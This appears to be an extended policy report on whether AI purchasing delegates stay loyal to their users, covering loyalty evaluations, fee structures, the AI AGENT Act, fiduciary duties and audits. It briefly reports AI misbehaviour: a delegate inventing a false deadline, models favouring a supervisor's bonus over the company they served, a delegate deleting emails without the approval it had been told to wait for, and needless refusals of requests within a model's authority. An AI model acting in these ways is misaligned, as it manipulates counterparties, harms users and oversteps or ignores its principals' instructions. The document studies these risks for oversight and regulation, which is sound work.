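*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, tests directly for loyalty. The AI model receives a contract stating its duties to the user and a file listing the user's spending limits and preferences. It then works through 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses, while automatic checks and an AI judge assess its behavior.

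The judge passed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios (82.5%) and in all seven business ones. Greenwood highlights failures in which the model refused requests within its authority, since repeated refusals can lose the user a deal even when the delegate is loyal.

The results are weak evidence about conflicts of interest. Only three scenarios tested whether a seller's payment had influenced the model, and the model passed all three. A model influenced by such payments a third of the time would still pass all three about 30% of the time. Greenwood also acknowledges that he chose the scenarios by hand, that he does not know how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs, and that GPT-4o mini only stood in for a real product. Because the contract required the model to be loyal, the test is better evidence of what a willing provider could achieve than of how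 existing delegates behave.

### The same deal for the user and for the provider

Researchers could test AI delegates for disloyalty with a version of the own-account comparison. Levitt and Syverson had to compare houses that agents owned with houses they sold for clients, and much of the later dispute was about whether the agents' own houses were better. With software, a tester can repeat exactly the same negotiation and change only who gets the money.

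Suppose a delegate has to buy a used car advertised at $10,000. In one version, its instructions say that the user keeps everything it saves. In the other, the provider keeps it. The car, the seller and the budget are the same in both. If the best possible price is $9,000, three delegates might do as follows:

| | Average price when the user keeps the saving | Average price when the provider keeps the saving | Loss from disloyalty | Loss from lack of skill |
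|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate A | $9,200 | $9,200 | $0 | $200 |
| Delegate B | $9,400 | $9,200 | $200 | $200 |
| Delegate C | $9,600 | $9,600 | $0 | $600 |

The test would catch Delegate B, which bargains harder for its provider than for its user. It would miss Delegate C, which serves the user worst, because Delegate C makes the same mistakes whoever benefits. The Canadian financial advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves would have passed for the same reason.

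The test is easy to repeat, so it could detect quite small differences. If prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of $500, about 100 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a $200 gap, and about 1,600 would usually be enough to detect a $50 gap.

The test would miss the harm to users if a provider limited every negotiation to three rounds, because the limit would apply in both versions. Training or search results that favour certain sellers could also affect both versions equally, and a tester would have to vary the sponsors at random, as Wu and colleagues did, to find that. A sentence about who keeps the saving may not influence a model the way a provider's real income influences the product. Testers would also need to examine the complete product, because Claude behaved so differently inside and outside Claude Code, but outsiders cannot redirect the savings in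 a product that somebody else runs.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a negotiation in which the user and the provider are the two beneficiaries. The closest is *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), which asked AI models for advice on a fictional company's investments. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, and in some versions the company was about to miss it by $30,000. Cutting a research programme would close the gap but harm the company's future. So and Imas told the models to be objective.

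When the chief executive's bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to an outside auditor. The difference was only marginally significant. In a follow-up test, So and Imas kept the decision and the reporting line the same and changed who would get the bonus. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. The confidence interval for this 8-point difference is 2.6 to 13.4 points, and only four models took part. In the main experiment, three of the eight models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus.

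These models favored the person they reported to at the expense of the company they were supposed to serve. A consumer's delegate takes its task from the user and its standing instructions from the provider, so either could count as its supervisor. If the delegate treats the user as its supervisor, the same tendency would make it bargain harder for the user. If it treats the provider as its supervisor, it could cost the user money without being told to. Telling the model about the conflict may not prevent this, since So and Imas found that general warnings about conflicts of interest did not eliminate the bias.

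## Which fee rules would carry over to AI delegates?

A provider that earns nothing extra from a bad deal has less reason to build a delegate that steers users into one. But the fee rules for human agents relied on conditions that may not hold for software, such as a starting price the agent could not influence or a payment an inspector could trace. How well these rules would carry over depends partly on how providers make money now.

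### Who pays for delegates in late 2026

OpenAI has tried several fee arrangements in little more than a year. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from online shops without leaving ChatGPT. The service was free for users, and merchants paid a "small fee on completed purchases" (OpenAI, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). From late January 2026, Shopify merchants who opted in paid 4% of each sale (Lagonsin, *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*, 2026). Merchants thought this too expensive, and OpenAI retired the feature in March (Ortutay and Sweet, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, 2026). Another problem was that users were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there (Retail Systems, *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*).

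Merchants now pay OpenAI mainly for advertising. ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers by October 2026, up from 20,000 in late August (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). Since September, American merchants have been able to connect a Shopify store to ChatGPT and advertise there (Nichols 2026, *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes 2026, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*). The $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak.

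In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its delegates pay by card once the user approves the purchase. For now, only American Pro subscribers can use it, and OpenAI takes no cut of purchases (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Google, by contrast, stopped charging $19.99 in six countries that month for a Gemini mode that carries out tasks (Rijo 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

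| Who pays | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Subscription | ChatGPT Pro, including Wallet |
| Advertiser | Payment for clicks, or bids aimed at results such as sales | ChatGPT's free tier |
| User and advertiser | Subscription with advertising | ChatGPT Go, at $8 a month |
| Merchant | Share of each sale | Instant Checkout, until March 2026 |

No large provider seems to charge consumers a share of what its delegate saves them, although that is the fee closest to a lawyer's contingency fee.

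### Three fees for the same negotiation

Suppose a delegate is bargaining over a used car. The first round should save the user $200, and each further round half as much as the one before. These figures already allow for the user's risk of losing the car. Each round costs the provider 5 cents in computing and carries a 1% chance that the seller walks away. The provider charges $20 a month, or $10 for each completed purchase, or 10% of the savings:

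| Fee | Provider's gain from the first round | Provider's gain from the third round | Rounds that pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a month | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | 0 |
| $10 per purchase | −$0.15 | −$0.15 | 0 |
| 10% of the savings | $19.95 | $4.95 | 9 |

The fee per purchase is the worst of the three for bargaining, because the provider risks losing its $10 in every round. It also rewards the provider for completing a purchase even when the user would do better to wait.

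A provider paid 10% of the savings stops after nine rounds, when the next one would save less than 50 cents. Continuing for 12 rounds would be best for the provider and user combined. The three missing rounds would save 68 cents and cost 15 cents, so stopping early wastes 53 cents. A human agent on the same 10%, whose time cost $15 a round, would stop after one round when four were worthwhile, wasting $130. If a round costs *c* and the agent's share of the savings is *s*, the agent skips worthwhile rounds that would save between *c* and *c*/*s*. This range shrinks in proportion to the cost of a round.

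A provider paid by flat subscription gets no share of the gain from bargaining, but when computing is cheap, a little goodwill is enough to justify another round. A round that costs 5 cents pays for itself if it raises the chance that the user renews for another month by a quarter of a percentage point. At $15 a round, the chance would have to rise by 75 points. But users may not notice how well their delegate bargains, and the provider gains no goodwill if they don't. The Anthropic employees whose delegates ran on a weaker model rated their deals as fair as the other employees rated theirs. A flat fee would therefore work much better if someone published comparisons of what different delegates achieve.

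Some providers charge for usage, much as lawyers charge by the hour. But at 8 cents a round, 100 useless rounds would cost the user only $8, so unnecessary work is a smaller worry than with lawyers, at least while rounds stay this cheap.

Software also removes one obstacle to Polinsky and Rubinfeld's cost-sharing scheme, because computing use is recorded automatically, whereas lawyers' hours are hard to check. A provider that kept 10% of the savings and paid 10% of the computing cost would bargain for all 12 rounds. But the scheme would recover only 53 cents in this example, and the user would have to trust the provider's meter.

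### Where the savings start

A share of the savings needs a starting price. In basketball the league and the union fix the pay scale for first-round draft picks, so an agent can't talk it down. Nobody does this for a used car. If savings count from the advertised price, the provider gains by choosing sellers who advertise high:

| | Car A | Car B, equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $10,000 | $11,000 |
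| Price after bargaining | $9,600 | $9,900 |
| Provider's 10% of the "savings" | $40 | $110 |
| User's total cost | $9,640 | $10,010 |

The user pays $370 more for Car B, and the provider earns $70 more. Sellers who expected many such delegates would also have reason to raise their advertised prices.

Basing the fee on savings below the user's own limit is no safer. A Visa executive gave Ortutay and Sweet the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. If the delegate found a pair for $110 and took 10% of the difference, the provider would earn $4. It would earn $9 if the delegate's questions had first led the user to raise the limit to $200. Users would learn to understate their limits and might miss good products as a result.

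For mass-produced goods, an independent firm could record what several shops charged for the same model the day before. This reference price would be hard to manipulate, and a fee based on savings against it would mostly reward searching, since few shops haggle over goods like headphones. Used cars and houses leave more room to bargain but have no such reference price, so a savings fee is least reliable for purchases where bargaining matters most.

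### Limits on the provider's share

A low fee cap risks reducing a human agent's effort, but this risk is much smaller for AI delegates. If a rule cut the provider's share of the savings from 10% to 1%, the delegate would stop after six rounds instead of nine and save $393.75 instead of $399.22, but the user would keep about $390 after the fee instead of $359. A human agent with a 1% share and a cost of $15 a round would need an expected gain of $1,500 to justify a round, and so would not bargain at all.

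A cap on what merchants pay is less useful because a provider limited to a 2% commission instead of 4% still earns something from merchants who pay and nothing from the others. The size of the commission may also matter less with software. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, the commission rate had little consistent effect on most models. A provider that decided a 2% commission was worth having could also give its delegate the same instruction as for 4%.

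### Payments that can be traced

The ban on paying mortgage brokers more for higher-rate loans applied to a payment that inspectors could find, because a lender paid a named person for a particular loan under a written pay plan. Lenders could still earn more from expensive loans, since the ban aimed only to protect borrowers from the person advising them. An AI delegate is not paid, so a similar rule would have to restrict the provider's income or require a barrier that keeps that income from influencing the delegate's choices.

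OpenAI has promised such a barrier, which it calls "answer independence" in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It says advertisements are labelled, appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. The promise addresses the right problem, but outsiders cannot easily verify it.

Instant Checkout shows how a payment can get past such a barrier without anyone intending it. OpenAI said the merchant's fee did not influence product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, alongside price, quality and availability, "to optimize the user experience". Only merchants who enabled it paid OpenAI a fee on each sale made through it, so a ranking that favours the feature also favours the merchants who pay.

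This looks like a proxy under the test in the mortgage rules, since the factor varies consistently with the payment and the provider can change its weight. There was also a legitimate reason to use it, because buying within the chat is quicker, but lenders could have said the same of "express" loans. The harm was probably limited, since the shopper got the same product either way and price also counted in the ranking.

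Proxies are harder to name when nobody chose them. If a provider trains a delegate to complete more purchases, the delegate may learn to favour certain sellers through patterns that don't appear in any list of ranking factors. A regulator would then have to test the working product with randomly assigned sponsors.

Payments that are not tied to a single purchase are even harder to trace. Google's Universal Cart lets people buy from shops such as Nike and Walmart through Google Search and Gemini, but what merchants pay and how the carts rank products remain undisclosed (Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*). Visa and OpenAI have not published the terms of their partnership. Genasci Smith and colleagues want providers to disclose referral fees, affiliate ties and revenue sharing that could influence a delegate. Few shoppers would read these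 disclosures, but inspectors would need them to enforce a ban.

### The closest match to the yield spread premium

Instant Checkout's 4% fee is the closest match to the yield spread premium among the arrangements that consumer delegates have used. The other side of the deal pays it, and it grows as the user pays more. But the incentive to find a more expensive product is much weaker. The provider gets 4 cents for each extra dollar the user spends, while the broker in the earlier mortgage example received roughly 57 cents for each extra dollar that the loan cost the borrower over seven years.

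The likeness is stronger when only some merchants pay the provider. Suppose a participating shop sells a suitcase for $100 and another shop sells the same one for $97. Choosing the first earns the provider $4 and costs the user an extra $3. A fixed fee on every purchase, wherever the delegate bought, would remove this reason to prefer one shop. It would also remove the reward for a higher price, though the provider would still gain more from a purchase than from advice to buy nothing. A card network could in principle collect such a fee because it already deals with millions of shops.

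An auction for the delegate's choice would come closer to the yield spread premium than either. If two shops each pay $80 for equally good suitcases and sell them for $90 and $120, the first can bid at most $10 for the sale and the second $40. The worse deal for the user would win, much as lenders could afford to pay brokers more for expensive loans. OpenAI already sells ChatGPT advertisements partly by auction. According to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), most campaigns now use bids per click or bids optimised for outcomes. The comparison fails as long as the auction decides only which advertisement appears and doesn't affect what the delegate buys.

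### The case for letting sellers pay

Most people who use these systems pay nothing. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026) and nearly 100 million paying ones (Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). A ban on money from merchants could leave the 1.1 billion who don't pay with a worse service or none. Something similar happened to small savers in Britain after the ban on commissions, although serving one more person costs far less with software than with a financial adviser. OpenAI makes this argument about free users to defend its advertising, but it lets them refuse advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*).

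Advertising also brings in little per person. Even at the Cyber Monday rate, it earns less than $3 a year for each weekly user who doesn't pay, compared with $96 from a Go subscription. The amount varies widely between users, because some countries have no advertisements yet. Still, a provider that earns so little from most users would be foolish to drive many of them away by selling them bad products.

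That argument depends on users noticing, and a small payment to the provider can accompany a much larger loss for the user. A 1% commission on a $1,000 ticket pays the provider $10, while a user who could have flown for $500 loses $500. Merchant payments are therefore easiest to defend where users see the alternatives before buying, as ChatGPT users do when a labelled advertisement appears beneath an answer.

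Delegates will make that harder. Constantin reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending or categories. A person who no longer looks at the options won't see the advertisements either, so a provider that relies on advertising will have to charge users, charge merchants for each sale, or let advertisers influence what the delegate buys.

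## Could AI delegates be licensed or bound by fiduciary duties?

Lawmakers could let providers keep taking money from merchants but forbid them to favour those merchants at the user's expense. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a rule of this kind in the AI AGENT Act, which he published as a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

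### The AI AGENT Act

The bill would let people send a delegate of their choice to any online platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The delegate's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and platforms could turn away unregistered delegates. A platform that refused a registered delegate on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal. Under such a law, Amazon would have had to report its reasons for blocking Meta's Muse.

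Under the U.S. Senate draft from June, a delegate could not act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can ask to see. The provider could not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. These duties are largely the same as the duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure that human agents owe, and they could not be waived by contract or user consent.

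The loyalty clause has a gap. The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software, and software gains nothing from a sale, so a provider could argue that the clause does not cover steering that benefits the company. The bans on foreseeable harm and on departing from users' expectations would probably cover most such steering, but the draft could easily name the provider too.

Unlike the rule for mortgage brokers, the bill would not ban payments from the other side of the deal. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Mark Warner's office allows for user fees, advertising that does not rely on tracking people, and possibly affiliate links, as long as the delegate does not put its own interests ahead of the user's. The provider would still have an incentive to steer users, and the FTC would have to detect when it did.

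The bill also does not settle who bears the loss when a delegate exceeds its authority or a merchant's web page tricks it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill leaves open whether that booking binds the user. The June draft would set up a group of federal agencies to study delegates' mistakes, but only to protect businesses and the government from them.

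### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues proposed a similar duty of loyalty in August 2026. It would bind both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the delegate to users. A duty on the software itself would be useless, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment.

The proposal has four parts. Providers would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the delegate. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user, for example by booking an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. They would need the user's informed consent to use their data for anything beyond the task, and the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes acts, such as some financial transactions.

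The data rule would apply even if the user lost nothing. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not the client is harmed, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would treat a company that collects market intelligence from its users' purchases the same way. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *Boardman v Phipps*.

| | AI AGENT Act | Stanford proposal |
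|---|---|---|
| Delegates covered | Those that act on platforms with more than 50 million American customers | Those with authority to act for a user, starting with fields such as finance and health care |
| Commercial ties | Allowed, if the delegate does not favour them at the user's expense | Disclosed, with no steering that materially harms the user |
| Use of data for advertising | Forbidden | Only with informed consent |
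| Approval of high-stakes acts | Left to the FTC | Required |

### Does agency law already apply?

Providers might owe users these duties without new law if courts treated providers as their users' agents. An agency relationship generally arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Amazon tells customers that its shopping assistant works for them. The customer gives instructions, can withdraw them and relies on the company to carry them out, much as a home seller relies on a listing agent. On this view, a provider that took a secret commission would already be in breach.

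Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to find an agency relationship. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the delegate cannot be the agent. They argue that the provider is probably not one either, because a principal must directly control what the agent does. They therefore see agency law as a template for a statute.

The point about control is weaker than it looks, because a lawyer is the client's agent even though the client does not control how the lawyer prepares for trial. A better reason for a statute is that a provider could write in its terms of service that it only supplies software, and courts might disagree for years about whether that clause frees it from fiduciary duties.

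According to the law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a wealth manager or law firm that uses AI to serve clients owes them fiduciary duties, but the developer that supplied the model does not. The gap in protection is therefore widest for general shopping assistants, whose providers have never belonged to a profession with such duties.

ZwillGen and the Stanford researchers suggest borrowing from ERISA, the American law on workplace pensions. Under ERISA, a firm is a fiduciary to the extent that it controls a plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, whatever it calls itself. A similar statute could make a provider a fiduciary while its delegate spends the user's money, but not while the same model helps with homework.

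ERISA also shows where such a statute would be hard to apply. The Labor Department tried for a decade to cover advisers who make a single recommendation, and lost in court. Control over money is easier to establish than a relationship of trust, so a delegate that pays with the user's card would be a fairly clear case. An assistant that only recommends a product would be as hard to classify as the one-time pension adviser.

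### The case for relying on consumer law

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority says existing law applies to AI delegates. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), it acknowledges the risk that a delegate may not be a "faithful servant", but concludes that a delegate is likely to break the law if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. The authority has already acted against websites that made false claims of urgency. In the negotiation experiments described earlier, one delegate did much the same when it invented a two-minute deadline to push a deal through.

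In the United States, the FTC asked for comments by 31 July 2026 on a policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems' outputs. The agency was mainly concerned with hidden ideological aims, but its reasoning may extend to commercial ones. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a company may be deceiving consumers if it designs its system to pursue aims contrary to users' reasonable expectations and the system gives inaccurate answers as a result. A provider that secretly told its delegate to exaggerate the merits of sponsors' products would seem to fit that description.

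However, the company can avoid the charge of deception by clearly disclosing the other aim. Disclosure would not protect it under the AI AGENT Act, because users could not consent to disloyalty. This difference matters because disclosure can backfire, as it did in the coin-jar experiments, and a user who delegates a whole purchase may never see the notice. Consumer law therefore protects users reasonably well against secret steering but poorly against disclosed steering.

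The FTC can also prohibit unfair practices that involve no deception. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the agency has used this power against manipulative website design and against app developers that misused personal data, and might use it against a provider that favours its own products. The FTC has not yet shown how it would treat AI delegates.

ZwillGen considers product liability as another route. A delegate can be safe, work as its maker intended and still cost its user money, so courts or lawmakers would have to broaden the definition of a defect to include design choices that foreseeably lead to disloyal results. ZwillGen doubts that this would fully replace a fiduciary duty, since product law is better suited to preventing injury than disloyalty.

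### AI that does licensed work

Regulators have rarely had to decide whether an AI system may do a job that requires a licence. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "robot lawyer" service could do. The case concerned advertising, so it did not settle whether software may do a lawyer's work or whose interests it must serve. In 2023 an Illinois law firm had sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the suit because the firm had not shown that it was harmed.

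AI often does licensed work under the supervision of a person who holds the licence. This works when a lawyer checks each draft, but ZwillGen describes a future in which one financial adviser nominally supervises 10,000 accounts that AI manages. An adviser who works 2,000 hours a year could spend only 12 minutes of them on each account. The adviser would still fear losing the licence but could do little about any particular trade.

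### Could an exam test loyalty?

Licensing the delegate itself would have one clear advantage over licensing a person, because its behaviour could be tested on a large scale. Exams for human agents mostly test knowledge, but an examiner could put an AI delegate through thousands of negotiations in which a merchant offers the delegate's provider money, and count how often the user gets a worse deal as a result.

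If a delegate never fails in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*. No failures in 3,000 trials would suggest a rate below 0.1%, so Greenwood's three scenarios about payments from sellers ruled out very little.

That figure would hold only for situations like those in the exam. A provider could train its delegate on published questions, as a driving school teaches the local test route, so the examiner would have to keep writing new ones. The examiner would also need to test the finished product, including the provider's standing instructions, because testing the model alone would have missed the bias in Claude Code.

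Updates are a more awkward problem. Under the June draft, the FTC or a certifier would have 180 days to evaluate a registration. A provider that updated its delegate every month could replace the version under review about six times in that period, and one new sentence in the delegate's standing instructions might change whom it favours. The remedy is to repeat the exam after every change. At 5 cents a round, an exam of 3,000 ten-round negotiations would cost $1,500 in computing, which is trivial for a large provider, whereas no profession could afford to re-examine its members that often.

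The bill as drafted would not require an exam before a delegate starts work. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they comply, so a delegate could apparently operate for up to six months before anyone checked. That makes the scheme closer to a public register than to a licence. The lighter approach avoids a demanding exam, which would most burden small firms and people who run a delegate only for themselves. The draft counts those people as providers, though they have no company with conflicting interests behind them. Stricter licensing of human trades has tended to reduce competition without clearly improving the service.

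A provider might also avoid registration. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill covers delegates that enter a platform through a special interface, but not those that operate the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. A provider that the FTC had removed from its register could try operating this way, much as thousands of brokers who left the securities industry kept selling insurance.

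### Taking a licence away

A provider with 100 million users has far more to lose than a mortgage broker, so even a small chance of losing its registration should strongly deter it, if it believes the regulator would follow through.

A regulator might not strike off a popular AI delegate, because every user would lose the service on the same day. A hint of this came in June 2026, when the Trump administration's export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the commerce secretary asking for the legal basis and a date when access would return. The administration soon lifted the controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those controls had nothing to do with loyalty to users, but a regulator that struck off a popular shopping delegate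 could expect similar letters.

Smaller penalties would be easier to use. The FTC could bar a delegate from arranging home loans but still let it buy groceries, since the draft would let the agency set the scope of a delegate's authority in particular markets. It could also order the provider to restore the last version that passed the tests, which no regulator can do with a human agent.

### Who would sue?

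In the earlier suitcase example, the provider earns $4 by choosing a shop that charges the user $3 more. No one would go to court over $3, and most users would never know they had lost it. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits alone would not hold providers to account, even if Congress gave users the right to sue. In October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The change would help someone with a large loss much more than the suitcase buyer.

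But a provider's disloyalty is easier to prove on a large scale than a human agent's. A single instruction may make a delegate favour shops that pay its provider when it buys for millions of people, so one internal document could prove the breach for all of them. For goods that several shops sell, the loss is the difference in price, as it was for the employees who sued Edison International. But those employees had a legal right to sue, which the June draft would not give users. Even if Congress added one, providers could try to block group claims in their terms of service, as many American companies do.

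Under the draft bill, users could complain to the FTC, which would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. If the provider gains $4 from each user and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $40 a user, or $400 million for ten million users, to make the steering unprofitable. The bill would allow penalties on that scale, so its deterrent effect depends mostly on how likely the FTC is to investigate.

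Licensing may be vulnerable to political influence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that the FTC is now more politicised and that the bill, especially its registration scheme, may assume the agency is more independent than it is. A government could favour friendly companies when it decides who may stay on the register.

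Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose that providers be required to report harmful incidents to the FTC, with shorter deadlines for more serious ones. This should work for obvious failures, such as when a delegate deleted a Meta researcher's emails in February 2026 after she had told it to wait for her approval. It would work less well for disloyalty, because a provider that profits from sending users to a partner's hotel is unlikely to report its own bookings as incidents.

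### What records could prove

The records that the bill would require could make up for some of this if they covered more than the delegate's actions. A record of actions might show only that a delegate searched three shops and bought a suitcase. To judge its loyalty, an auditor would also need to know which options it rejected, their prices, what instructions it was following and which sellers paid the provider.

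Even a full record would not always explain a delegate's choice. Goodman notes that AI systems cannot yet reliably explain their own reasoning, and that when several delegates deal with one another, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to any of them. A delegate also has to guess how its user weighs price against quality or ethics, and an honest mistake can look just like favouritism. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar she cites, concludes that applying the duty of loyalty to AI would take new mechanisms in both the design of AI systems and the rules that govern them.

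An auditor with records of many purchases could often tell mistakes from favouritism. If half of the suitable sellers pay the provider, and the auditor finds 1,000 purchases in which the delegate passed over a better option, honest mistakes should favour paying sellers about 500 times. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 540, so the provider would need to explain a figure of 700. The explanation might be innocent, for example that paying sellers supply more detailed product data, so the auditor would also want to run tests that assign the payments at random.

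This requires someone to collect records from thousands of people. The draft would give the records to each user, who could also have them deleted, which protects privacy but makes audits harder. The auditor would also need to know which delegate made each purchase. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that a delegate now usually logs in with the user's own credentials, so a shop cannot tell the delegate from the user. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for identifying delegates, but it would not require providers to adopt them. The Stanford researchers would make adoption a condition of registration.

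### Certifiers who work for users

The bill would let the FTC hand much of the checking to private certifiers. The FTC would have to presume that a certified provider had met its duties unless it could show otherwise. Providers would therefore want certificates, and would presumably prefer lenient certifiers. The June draft would exclude any certifier that a single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue. But a certifier that got a fifth of its revenue from each of five providers would still qualify, even though all its revenue would come from the industry it certifies.

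Consumer Reports, the American nonprofit that tests products, is a more natural candidate because it exists to serve buyers. It is working with Stanford on ways to evaluate delegates, and its *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop attended by staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the project's aims include a handbook on loyalty and research into trustmarks, the labels that tell consumers a product meets some standard.

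Consumer Reports may not stay neutral, however. Its *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes the organization's prototype buying delegate, for which Visa handles the payments, and a second prototype that supplies its trust signals to other companies' delegates. If Consumer Reports turned these into businesses, it would be certifying its competitors and its customers.

The players' unions in American sport deal with every agent in the league and can shut out those they have not certified. Consumer Reports can publish a bad rating of an AI delegate, but it cannot stop shops from dealing with it. Shoppers have no union with legal power to represent them, and a person who buys one suitcase has less reason to join one than a basketball player who depends on the league for a living.

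Some of this could be copied without a union. Users could agree to send their delegates' records to a body funded by their own subscriptions, which could look for patterns across providers. The bill's rule that platforms may refuse unregistered delegates could provide the power to exclude. That power may matter more than a label for shoppers, since licence badges did little to sway customers hiring tradespeople online. A platform's software could check a delegate's certificate on every visit, even if the user had never heard of it.
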